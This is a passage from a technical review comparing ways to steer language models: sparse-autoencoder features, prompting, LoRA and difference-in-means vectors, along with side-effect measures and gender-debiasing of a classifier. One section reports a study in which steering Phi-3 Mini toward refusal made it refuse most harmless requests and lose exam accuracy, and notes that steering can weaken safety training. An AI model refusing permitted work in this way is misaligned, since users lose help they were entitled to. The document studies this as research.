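For the prompting baseline, another language model writes a prompt instructing Gemma to include the concept in its answer. Full fine-tuning retrains all the weights on the examples, and AxBench includes it only for the smaller model. LoReFT has the same training goal as LoRA, also tested, but learns a small correction to the activations instead of the weights. ReFT-r1, which the AxBench team introduced, learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. The benchmark also covers difference in means and linear probes. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation to classify whether the concept is present, and its weights can also serve as a steering vector.

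AxBench tests SAEs in two ways. The first strengthens the feature whose label supplied the concept. The second uses the training examples to choose the feature whose activation best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. These are the scores on Gemma 2 9B, out of a possible 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
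| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting scored five to eight times as high as the SAEs. Difference in means also beat them, clearly at layer 20 and barely at layer 31. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

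In the last two rows, picking the feature that best detects the concept gained nothing over trusting the label, so detection may be the wrong thing to select for. Jørgensen and Hansen raise a general reason to expect this with SAE encoders, and it applies to probes as well. Suppose a concept of strength c adds c to the first number of an activation, and something unrelated, of strength n, adds n to both the first and the second. The activation is (c + n, n), and the best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which gives exactly c. The detector's direction is therefore (1, −1), while the concept's own direction is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activation raises the concept by 2 and lowers the unrelated quantity by 1, so steering with a direction that detects the concept perfectly can also change something unrelated.

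### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. They sampled 100 features from every layer of the two Gemma models and gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores are based on the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most directly, which they find by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores.

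The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among those 20. For the output score, they strengthen the feature heavily while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and look at the token from the list that now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

(1 − r/|V|) · p

and subtract the same quantity without the intervention. Since r is tiny compared with |V| for any likely token, the output score is roughly the probability that the push gives to the feature's best word.

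Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. One layer-8 feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues turned it up a little, nothing relevant happened, and when they turned it up a lot, the model repeated "school", as though it had just read "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and when it was turned up to a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. The few features that scored high on both tended to behave like the "primary" feature. One whose top word was "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

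Discarding features with output scores below 0.9 raised the average number of promoted tokens in a 20-token text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score already measures whether strengthening a feature makes those tokens likely. Rerunning AxBench was a better test, because its judge checks for the labelled concept rather than a list of tokens.

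In that rerun on Gemma 2 9B, SAEs scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 when only features with an output score of at least 0.1 were kept. Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But their unfiltered SAEs had already scored 0.293 and 0.387, far above AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140, so filtering itself raised the scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

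The baseline may be higher partly because Arad and colleagues used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and a new sample of instructions. Another likely cause is that they average each of the three ratings over all answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another follows the instruction without the concept, with 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores both answers 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result. The scores for LoRA and the other methods compared came from AxBench, so they weren't raised in this way.

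Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the 0.546 is an average over only the concepts whose feature passed, while LoRA's 0.602 covers all 500. An editor who needs a particular concept can't skip it just because its feature is weak. The output score is still useful, since it takes about six seconds per feature to compute and lets the editor identify in advance features that are unlikely to work.

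### New labels for old features

In a May 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen put more of the blame on the labels. AxBench took its concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have labelled many SAE features. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced these labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, had given their own posts.

To match features with tags, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens on which a feature is active. If the fraction exceeds a threshold, the feature counts as predicting the tag for that post. They scored the predictions with a variant of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that are predicted). The variant corrects for how common each tag is and, with the setting they chose, penalizes false alarms heavily. For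 a tag on 1% of posts, one false alarm counts about as much as ten missed posts. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs per forum.

On several of the 11 forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but prompting remained ahead. The researchers also chose a clamping value for each feature from 20 candidates between 100 and 575. AxBench had likewise chosen a strength for each concept, although on fewer answers, contrary to their claim that it used one strength for all features. Finer tuning probably explains little of the gain, because their run with 100 random Neuronpedia features and the original labels gave results close to AxBench's.

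The new labels probably explain more. Prompting also improved when the concepts were Stack Exchange tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that Gemma understands the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved too, but they compared their results with its old score on the old concepts, so "close to LoRA" overstates how well SAEs would do on equal terms. Easier labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone. The features they selected also steered better than random ones when both groups kept their Neuronpedia labels, so they had found better features as well as better labels. Most of that benefit remained without the output-score filter, which is surprising if detecting a concept and producing it are as separate as Arad and colleagues found.

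The judge may also have scored SAEs somewhat too low. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a feature labelled "spain" and asked for an example of a code block, the model wrote its code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it zero for the concept. With a "training" feature, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and again got zero. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favours some methods over others. A larger concern is that the result may not hold for other models, since the same procedure failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with publicly available SAEs.

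### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If labels were the main problem, SAEs with easily described features should steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs that covered three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with AxBench's method, using 100 features per SAE.

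They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of SAEs and asks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Apart from ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The correlation over 4,005 pairs of SAEs was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared among those with more than 500. These correlations are between whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more interpretable of two features in the same SAE is better for steering.

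Wang and colleagues also tried choosing features by how much strengthening them changes the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens, in either direction. This criterion ignores what the feature means. Their steering scores allow a cleaner comparison with the output score, because every row comes from the same team and set-up:

| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
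|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in token probabilities | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selection by output score raised the results by 70 to 80%, which supports Arad and colleagues' main claim. But on the 9B model, the better rule reached only 0.289, less than half of LoRA's score at the same layer in AxBench and slightly below difference in means. The concepts and SAEs were different, so the comparison is rough. Wang and colleagues put the average advantage of their rule over the output score at 52.52%, although the averages in the table imply about 30%. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably makes the result better than it would be on new features.

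The improvement from selection had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.069). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. This conclusion is too strong, because they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain, not with the steering score after selection. An SAE with a high initial score could gain little and still have the highest score of the 90 after selection.

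Using several features at once does not solve the selection problem either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested ranking methods on three tasks and found that none gave steadily better steering as more top-ranked features were added. Some feature sets did better when their lower-ranked half was replaced with random picks from nearby ranks.

### A comparison that put SAEs first

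Han, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked the methods very differently in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*. They tried to make Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B express six emotions, such as anger, in continuations of short everyday scenes. GPT-4 rated the emotion in the text before and after each edit, and an edit counted as a success if the rating went up.

For neuron editing, they estimated how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the emotion word and multiplied the activations of the 400 to 500 most relevant ones by a constant. The steering vector was a difference in means. For the SAE, they ranked features by estimated effect on the probability of the emotion word, turned each of the top ten up very high, and clamped the one that made the model repeat the right word. Fine-tuning changed only the MLP's output matrix in the chosen layer. The table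 gives success rates averaged over the six emotions, with a dash where they found no suitable SAE feature.

| Model and layer | Neuron editing | SAE | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 38% | – | 100% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 34% | 98% | 83% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 47% | 73% | 62% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 46% | – | 100% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 15 | 45% | – | 99% | 26% |
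| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 48% | 96% | 47% | 27% |

Han and colleagues conclude that SAEs are the most reliable method, which is true at every layer where they had an SAE feature to use. But an editor can choose the layer, and the steering vector at its best layer succeeded every time on both models, slightly more often than the SAE at its best layer.

Several differences from AxBench favour SAEs. Six basic emotions are much easier targets than 500 machine-written labels, and the experimenters could check by hand that they had the right feature for each. They chose each feature by its effect on the output, which AxBench did not do. GPT-4 rated only the emotion, so an angry answer that strayed from the question could still count as a success, although the researchers screened out repetitive and garbled text. They didn't test prompting, and their fine-tuning could change only one matrix. Its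 poor result is therefore weak evidence about LoRA, which beat the SAEs easily in AxBench.

They also tested whether an edit affects the meaning of a concept or just the word for it. They strengthened anger after the prompt "Your morning starts with your favorite breakfast. You feel" and measured the average probability of several groups of words over the next 20 tokens. The SAE raised the probability of "anger" about a thousandfold and the other two methods only seven- to ninefold, so most of its advantage may be that it intervened more strongly. Neuron editing and the steering vector are easier to compare because they raised "anger" by similar amounts. The steering vector raised synonyms such as "fury" about ninefold and related words such as "argument" twentyfold, while neuron editing less than doubled the synonyms and left the related words unchanged. This fits Han and colleagues' view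 that their neurons control a word rather than a concept, but the test used only one prompt.

The paper reports that the edits did little harm to general ability and sometimes even improved it. Llama's apparent improvement comes entirely from HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, where its score rises from 60% to between 75% and 79% after every edit, including fine-tuning. Because the jump is similar for every method, it looks more like a change in how the test was scored. On the other four tests, the SAE edit lowered the average from 64.2% to 61.6%, a larger drop than any other method caused.

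### Cleaned steering vectors and neuron output vectors

An SAE can also improve a steering vector without replacing it. Researchers have used SAE features to clean vectors of unrelated content, such as the text length that can end up in a politeness vector. The decomposition follows from the SAE's own equations. Write z̄ⱼ⁺ and z̄ⱼ⁻ for feature j's average activation on texts with and without the concept, and ē⁺ and ē⁻ for the average reconstruction errors. The difference in means is then exactly

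v = Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ⁺ − z̄ⱼ⁻)·dⱼ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

To clean v, an editor keeps only the terms whose features belong to the concept. Encoding the two sets of texts separately, as here, is better than feeding v itself to the SAE. Feature activations cannot be negative, so an SAE given v cannot represent a feature being weaker in the first set.

The cleaned vector keeps information from the examples about how much each feature should change, which clamping a single feature doesn't use. But the editor again has to decide which features to keep, and the feature-selection experiments suggest that neither labels nor rankings are reliable for this. Dropping the error term also removes any part of the concept that the SAE never captured.

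In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that someone editing a model may not need an SAE or labelled examples. They used the output vectors of a model's MLP neurons as steering vectors. To choose the neurons, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search used the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neurons, and the words that the Jacobian lens associates with their output. In the open models they tested, these vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

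This seems to conflict with the poor results for neuron editing on emotions, but the two interventions are different. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off. Han and colleagues multiplied the neurons' existing activations, which changes the residual stream by

Σᵢ (β − 1)·aᵢ(x)·dᵢ

where β is the multiplier. If a scene about breakfast barely activates the neurons for anger, every aᵢ(x) is close to zero and even a large β adds little. Using dᵢ as a steering vector removes that dependence on the context. It also removes what made the neuron selective, so the vector now pushes on every token to which the editor applies it.

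## What else changes when a single feature is steered

A steered model can score well on AxBench and still have lost abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. Anthropic's social-bias study found losses of this kind at high steering strengths. At about the same time, a team from EleutherAI and Microsoft measured such losses from an edit with an obvious practical use.

### Strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini

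*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests more often. The researchers asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates to 12 on 250 test prompts and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently. The table compares steering that feature, at two strengths, with using a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. The requests come from Wild Guard, a test set that includes attempts to trick the model, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

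| | Original model | Safety prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher strength, the edit also cut the average success rate of attacks spread over several turns from 56% to 33%. With the safety prompt, the rate was slightly lower, at 29%, and the model lost almost no accuracy.

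Strengthening a refusal feature made the model get more exam questions wrong, but the researchers found no refusals among its answers. On MMLU, it picked option C far more often than any other. To test whether refusal itself was the cause, they strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead, and accuracy sometimes fell even further. With that feature strengthened, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B similarly raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68% to 59%.

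So the damage doesn't seem specific to refusal, but the researchers could not explain its cause. They suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure about a prompt, which would at least leave unrelated questions unaffected. Steering a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training.

### Measuring side effects feature by feature

Exams are too slow to run on every feature, and a lower score reveals little about how the edit caused it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two simpler quantities for 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan tested each feature on 48-token passages from Wikipedia. Some passages activate the feature strongly, some are random, and in others the feature is weak or inactive. Duan added the feature's direction at the last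 token, with a strength of 1.

Stability is how consistently the edit pushes the output the same way. Let Δℓᵢ be the change in the model's token scores in passage i, and Δℓ̄ the average change over all n passages. Then

stability = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ̄)|

A value of 1 means that the edit changes the scores along the same line in every passage. The absolute value ignores the sign, so Duan also computes a signed version, which falls if the edit has the opposite effect in some passages. Even unrelated effects score above zero, because each change is compared with an average that includes it. If all n changes have the same size and are perpendicular to each other, the stability is 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 passages.

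Collateral spread is how many later features the edit disturbs per unit of effect on the output. Duan takes a fixed panel of frequently active features from the SAE of a later layer, counts those whose activation changes by more than 0.05, and divides by the size of the change in token scores:

collateral = (average number of panel features that move) / (average of ‖Δℓᵢ‖)

Without the division, a stronger push would look worse just for being stronger. But the count does not separate damage from intended consequences, so the collateral goes up if strengthening a feature for Paris also activates a later feature for France.

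### Why a direction disturbs later features

For a small push, calculus gives a good approximation of what happens later. Let φⱼ(h) be the activation of later feature j when the residual stream is h. Adding α·d to the stream changes this activation by

φⱼ(h + α·d) − φⱼ(h) ≈ α · (∇φⱼ(h)·d)

The gradient ∇φⱼ(h) is the direction to which feature j is most sensitive. The edit moves feature j in proportion to how closely d aligns with this gradient, even if j is unrelated to the concept. At a strength of 1, every panel feature with a sensitivity above 0.05 along d adds to the collateral. The earlier example of two overlapping concepts showed the same problem on a small scale, and here it affects everything that later layers compute from the stream.

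The gradient also depends on h, so the same push along d can move different features in different passages, which lowers stability.

### Predicting side effects without steering

If this argument is right, a feature whose direction lies close to many others should cause more side effects, and anyone with the SAE can measure that closeness without running an edit. Duan called this closeness crowding and combined it with other statistics that take little compute, including the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, how often it is active together with other features, and the size of its direct effect on token scores. Duan fitted a regression on some of the features and tested it on the rest. The first two columns of numbers give the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. The last column lists the best single statistic and its correlation.

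| Model | Signed stability | Number of later features moved | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding, for features moved (0.47) |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on token scores, for features moved (0.39) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of encoder vector, for signed stability (0.35) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on token scores, for features moved (0.46) |

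In all four models, the combined statistics predicted side effects better than a feature's frequency or typical activation did. But crowding, the focus of the argument, was the most predictive statistic only in GPT-2 small, so an editor would have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE.

Some of these correlations may reflect the size of the effect, since an edit that changes the output more will also tend to move more features. For the stability scores, Duan controlled for effect size and the feature's natural activation. Most of the correlation remained in GPT-2 small, Pythia and Llama, but in Gemma it fell from 0.40 to 0.24. Duan did not apply the same correction to the number of features moved.

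Duan then ranked features that were not used to fit the regression, from "clean" (high predicted stability and low predicted collateral) to "messy". Duan steered the 25 to 32 features at each end of the ranking on new passages, and the next table shows the results. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. Collateral values are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
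|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214* | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212* | 0.209 and 0.281 |

GPT-2 small was the only model in which selection improved both stability and collateral. The gain there was smaller when selected features were compared with random ones, which an editor would otherwise use, instead of the worst ones. Stability was 0.61 instead of 0.58, and collateral was 9% lower, which could be chance. The reduction in collateral of about a quarter in Llama is more impressive, because the clean and messy features changed the output by almost the same amount. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many features, prediction still worked, but selection improved stability instead of collateral.

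The low stability in the two larger models seems more important than these differences. A stability near 0.2 means that the effect in a typical passage is almost perpendicular to the average effect, and this was true of the clean features too.

All of these pushes were very small. In the GPT-2 small test, the shift in next-token probabilities rounds to 0.000, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used clamping values of at least 100. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2 small, the advantage in collateral effects weakened. The ranking may therefore be a poor guide to edits strong enough to change behaviour, and it doesn't measure whether steering a clean feature makes its concept appear in the text.

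A similar advance check exists for steering vectors made by difference in means. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the differences between individual training examples point in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the concept are well separated. Both properties can be measured without steering, but they predict how well steering will work, not its side effects.

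### SAE directions against random directions

The first-order formula becomes inaccurate as the push gets stronger, because later layers partly correct small disturbances but not large ones. In a 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B, researchers used this behaviour to test which directions a model uses in its own computation. They expected later layers to damp a push in an arbitrary direction as if it were noise, and to respond at a lower strength to a push along a direction the model uses.

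One experiment tested difference-in-means directions for three contrasts: English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. Each direction came from two sets of 30 prompts that differed only in the concept. For comparison, the experiment also tested the SAE features most active on each test prompt, and random directions made by subtracting the activations of randomly chosen texts. Each test rotated an early activation towards one of these directions without changing its length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved.

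Later layers responded to the difference-in-means directions at much smaller angles than to the SAE directions, which in most cases behaved like the random ones. This held whether the SAE features were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class (Mandarin features on English text, for example) or picked at random. Adding the direction instead of rotating towards it gave the same result. The response also seems to track the model's behaviour. In Qwen, steering towards Mandarin worked best at about 20 degrees, where some 80% of output tokens were Mandarin, and later layers responded most strongly at about the same angle.

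This comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs because a change of language affects almost everything about a text, while a single feature may represent one small part of it. The main tests also used a very early layer, layer 2 in both Gemma and Llama, and Arad and colleagues found that features in the first half of Gemma's layers have little direct influence on the output. The two kinds of direction still differed clearly at layer 8 in Gemma, but that layer is also in the first half of the model.

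If the result holds at the layers where people usually steer, it could explain part of the damage in Phi-3 Mini. When a feature has to be pushed a long way before it has any effect, the push is large enough to disturb much else in the model.

### How one feature's effect varies between contexts

Duan's stability score reduces a feature's effects to one number, so it cannot show whether an unstable feature has two distinct effects or fifty. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied the full pattern of effects with a method called Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They used three SAEs of about 65,000 features each at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in token scores. They measured this change relative to the SAE's full reconstruction instead of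 the original activation, so that the reconstruction error would not count as an effect of the feature.

They first scale each change to length 1, which leaves only its direction. If S is the sum of the n scaled changes, the average cosine between pairs of them is

concentration = (‖S‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Concentration equals 1 if removing the feature always changes the scores in the same direction, and is near 0 if the changes are unrelated. A feature with high concentration acts like a fixed steering vector on the output. For other features, the method checks whether the changes lie along one line in both directions, form a few clusters, or stay within a small number of dimensions.

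Hoang and colleagues compared features for stored facts with features for operations on the prompt. They found the fact features with a task that changes the country the model assigns to a city but keeps attributes such as its language and continent. The operation features were active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying a rule about made-up words, or translating.

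| Features | With enough data | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | 10,632 | 25 (0.2%) | 2,032 (19%) | 8,549 (80%) |
| Operations on the prompt | 239 | 3 (1%) | 3 (1%) | 233 (97%) |

The remaining 26 fact features had effects along one line with both signs or in a few clusters.

The model's performance depends heavily on the operation features, even though they have no consistent direction. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words among distractors and give the label the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activations left it at 94% on average.

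Instability is therefore not always a fault in a feature. A feature that helps the model copy words should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, yet it would still score low on Duan's measure. Whether or not the instability is a fault, an editor cannot reproduce such a feature's effect with a fixed change to the token scores.

The result for facts is harder to interpret. In one of the three SAEs, the selection procedure picked 12,900 features for the city task, about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these presumably have little to do with countries. The procedure was more selective in the other two SAEs, where 30% and 36% of the features with enough data had effects confined to a few dimensions, compared with 14% in the first. Features whose effects had a single consistent direction were rare in all three. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature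 for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and shift the associated language towards Spanish in another.

### One direction that steers for four tasks

A concept could still be a direction in the residual stream even if its effect on the output varies, since later layers may use it differently in each context. In November 2026, John Hewitt of Columbia University challenged the idea of concepts as directions more directly in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He tests two assumptions that usually come with the idea: that moving further along a direction means more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

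As a counterexample to the assumption about strength, he trained a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢ·v steers a language model toward task i and none of the others. One task was to write with negative sentiment. In the first-order formula, a larger α makes the effect bigger but never changes its kind, so the formula must fail badly somewhere between these strengths. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe could produce this behaviour, because a larger step along v may end in a different basin.

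Adding two steering vectors does not always combine their effects. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for its own task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences in means more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. Gradient descent can find very strange directions when someone optimizes for them, and these need not resemble the directions a model uses for concepts. But he argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness formally in a way that rules out his examples, and grants that this may be possible.

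His reply counters a general suspicion of trained vectors, but it is less convincing for these particular ones, because Hewitt trained them to break the two assumptions. Nobody designs a difference in means or an SAE to do that. His experiments prove that such directions exist but don't show how often an editor would come across one, and he accepts that other directions may behave linearly. But an editor can't tell from a direction alone whether it will, so an edit that passed its tests at one strength needs testing again at any other, and two edits that work separately need testing together.

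## Removing gender from an occupation classifier

Most of the damage described so far came from strengthening a feature on every token. Ablating a feature changes nothing on tokens where it is inactive, so it should do less harm. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, first released in 2024, on an occupation classifier that had learned to rely on gender. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has a person inspect the features a classifier relies on and remove those irrelevant to its task.

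The experiment uses Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every training example right from gender alone. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender does not predict profession there.

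Each classifier is a language model with a linear layer on top. Marks and colleagues built one on Pythia-70M and one on Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia, they averaged the next-to-last layer's activations over all the tokens in each biography and trained a logistic regression on these averages, leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

### Estimating what each feature contributes

The Pythia SAEs cover the embeddings and the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, which makes more than 600,000 features. A feature's contribution is the rise in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero:

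IEⱼ = m(zⱼ = 0) − m(zⱼ),  m = −log p(correct profession)

IE stands for indirect effect. Computing it exactly takes a separate run for every feature, so Marks and colleagues approximate it with gradients. The simplest approximation, attribution patching, assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as zⱼ falls to zero:

IEⱼ ≈ −zⱼ · ∂m/∂zⱼ

One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for all features at once. The estimate fails when a feature is so active that small changes in its activation don't affect the loss. Suppose the loss is 1 − z when the feature's activation z is below 1, and zero otherwise. At z = 2, the slope is zero, so the estimated contribution is zero, although removing the feature would raise the loss by 1.

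Integrated gradients, which the researchers used instead, averages the slope at ten points between zero and the actual value:

IEⱼ ≈ −zⱼ · (1/10) Σₖ ∂m/∂zⱼ, evaluated at (k/10)·zⱼ for k = 0, …, 9

In the example, the slope is −1 at five of the points and 0 at the other five. The average is −0.5, so the estimate is −2 × −0.5 = 1, which is correct. Marks and colleagues found that the simpler method underestimates effects mainly in the earliest layers. That would have been a serious flaw here, because much of the gender information was right at the start of the network.

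The method sums each feature's contributions over the tokens of a biography, averages the totals over biographies, and keeps the features above a threshold. This left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, few enough for a person to inspect. The SAEs' reconstruction errors also contribute, but nobody can interpret them, so any gender information in them stays.

### The judgements and the results

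For each feature, the judge looked at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely. In the 2024 version of the paper, Marks and colleagues show a feature that is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". They ablated this feature but kept one that is active on nursing words such as "RN". They judged 55 of the 67 Pythia features and 43 of the 46 Gemma features irrelevant to the job.

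The next table gives accuracy on the balanced test set, in percent. For gender, 50% is ideal because the classifier's answers are then unrelated to gender. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and job.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
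| Before the edit | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept-based baseline | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
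| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Retraining here means fitting the linear layer again on the same biased training set, with the features still ablated. After this step, both classifiers are about as accurate as ones trained on balanced data. Surprisingly, retraining doesn't bring the bias back, even though gender still predicts the job perfectly in that set. Whatever gender information survived the ablation must be harder for the linear layer to use than the job information.

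Gemma's accuracies before retraining suggest that the classifier did poorly because it had begun to predict one profession too often for both genders. The four groups are equal in size, so overall accuracies of 76.0% on profession and 51.5% on gender imply 74.5% accuracy on profession for people who break the stereotype. Since the worst group is at 50%, one of the two stereotype-breaking groups must be at about 50% and the other at about 99%. Such a bias towards one profession would arise if the ablation had shifted the activations relative to a threshold learned beforehand, and retraining easily corrects a shift like that.

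The judge's choices did about as well as choosing the features by their measured effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, at least on Pythia. (The 62.9% in that row cannot be right if the groups are equal, because the other two figures imply at least 68%.)

The concept-based baseline is a form of concept bottleneck, in which the classifier's only inputs are a biography's similarity scores to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma, it comes fairly close to SHIFT with retraining, and it needs no SAE. But someone has to list the relevant concepts in advance, whereas SHIFT's judge only has to recognise irrelevant ones.

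Ablating neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers chose them using the balanced labels. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for predicting occupation. The researchers had meant to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they couldn't interpret them. On a scale from 0 to 100, human raters gave the leading neurons for this task an average interpretability of 36.0, and the leading features 81.5. However, the researchers counted single coordinates of the residual stream and of each block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues found that this choice puts neurons at a large disadvantage, so the comparison is weak evidence about hidden units.

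### Why the edit needs no balanced labels

Most methods for removing an unwanted cue need labelled examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer, such as male nurses. SHIFT relies instead on the judge, who already knows that "née" has nothing to do with being a nurse. Marks and colleagues used the balanced set only to measure the results and to build the comparison methods.

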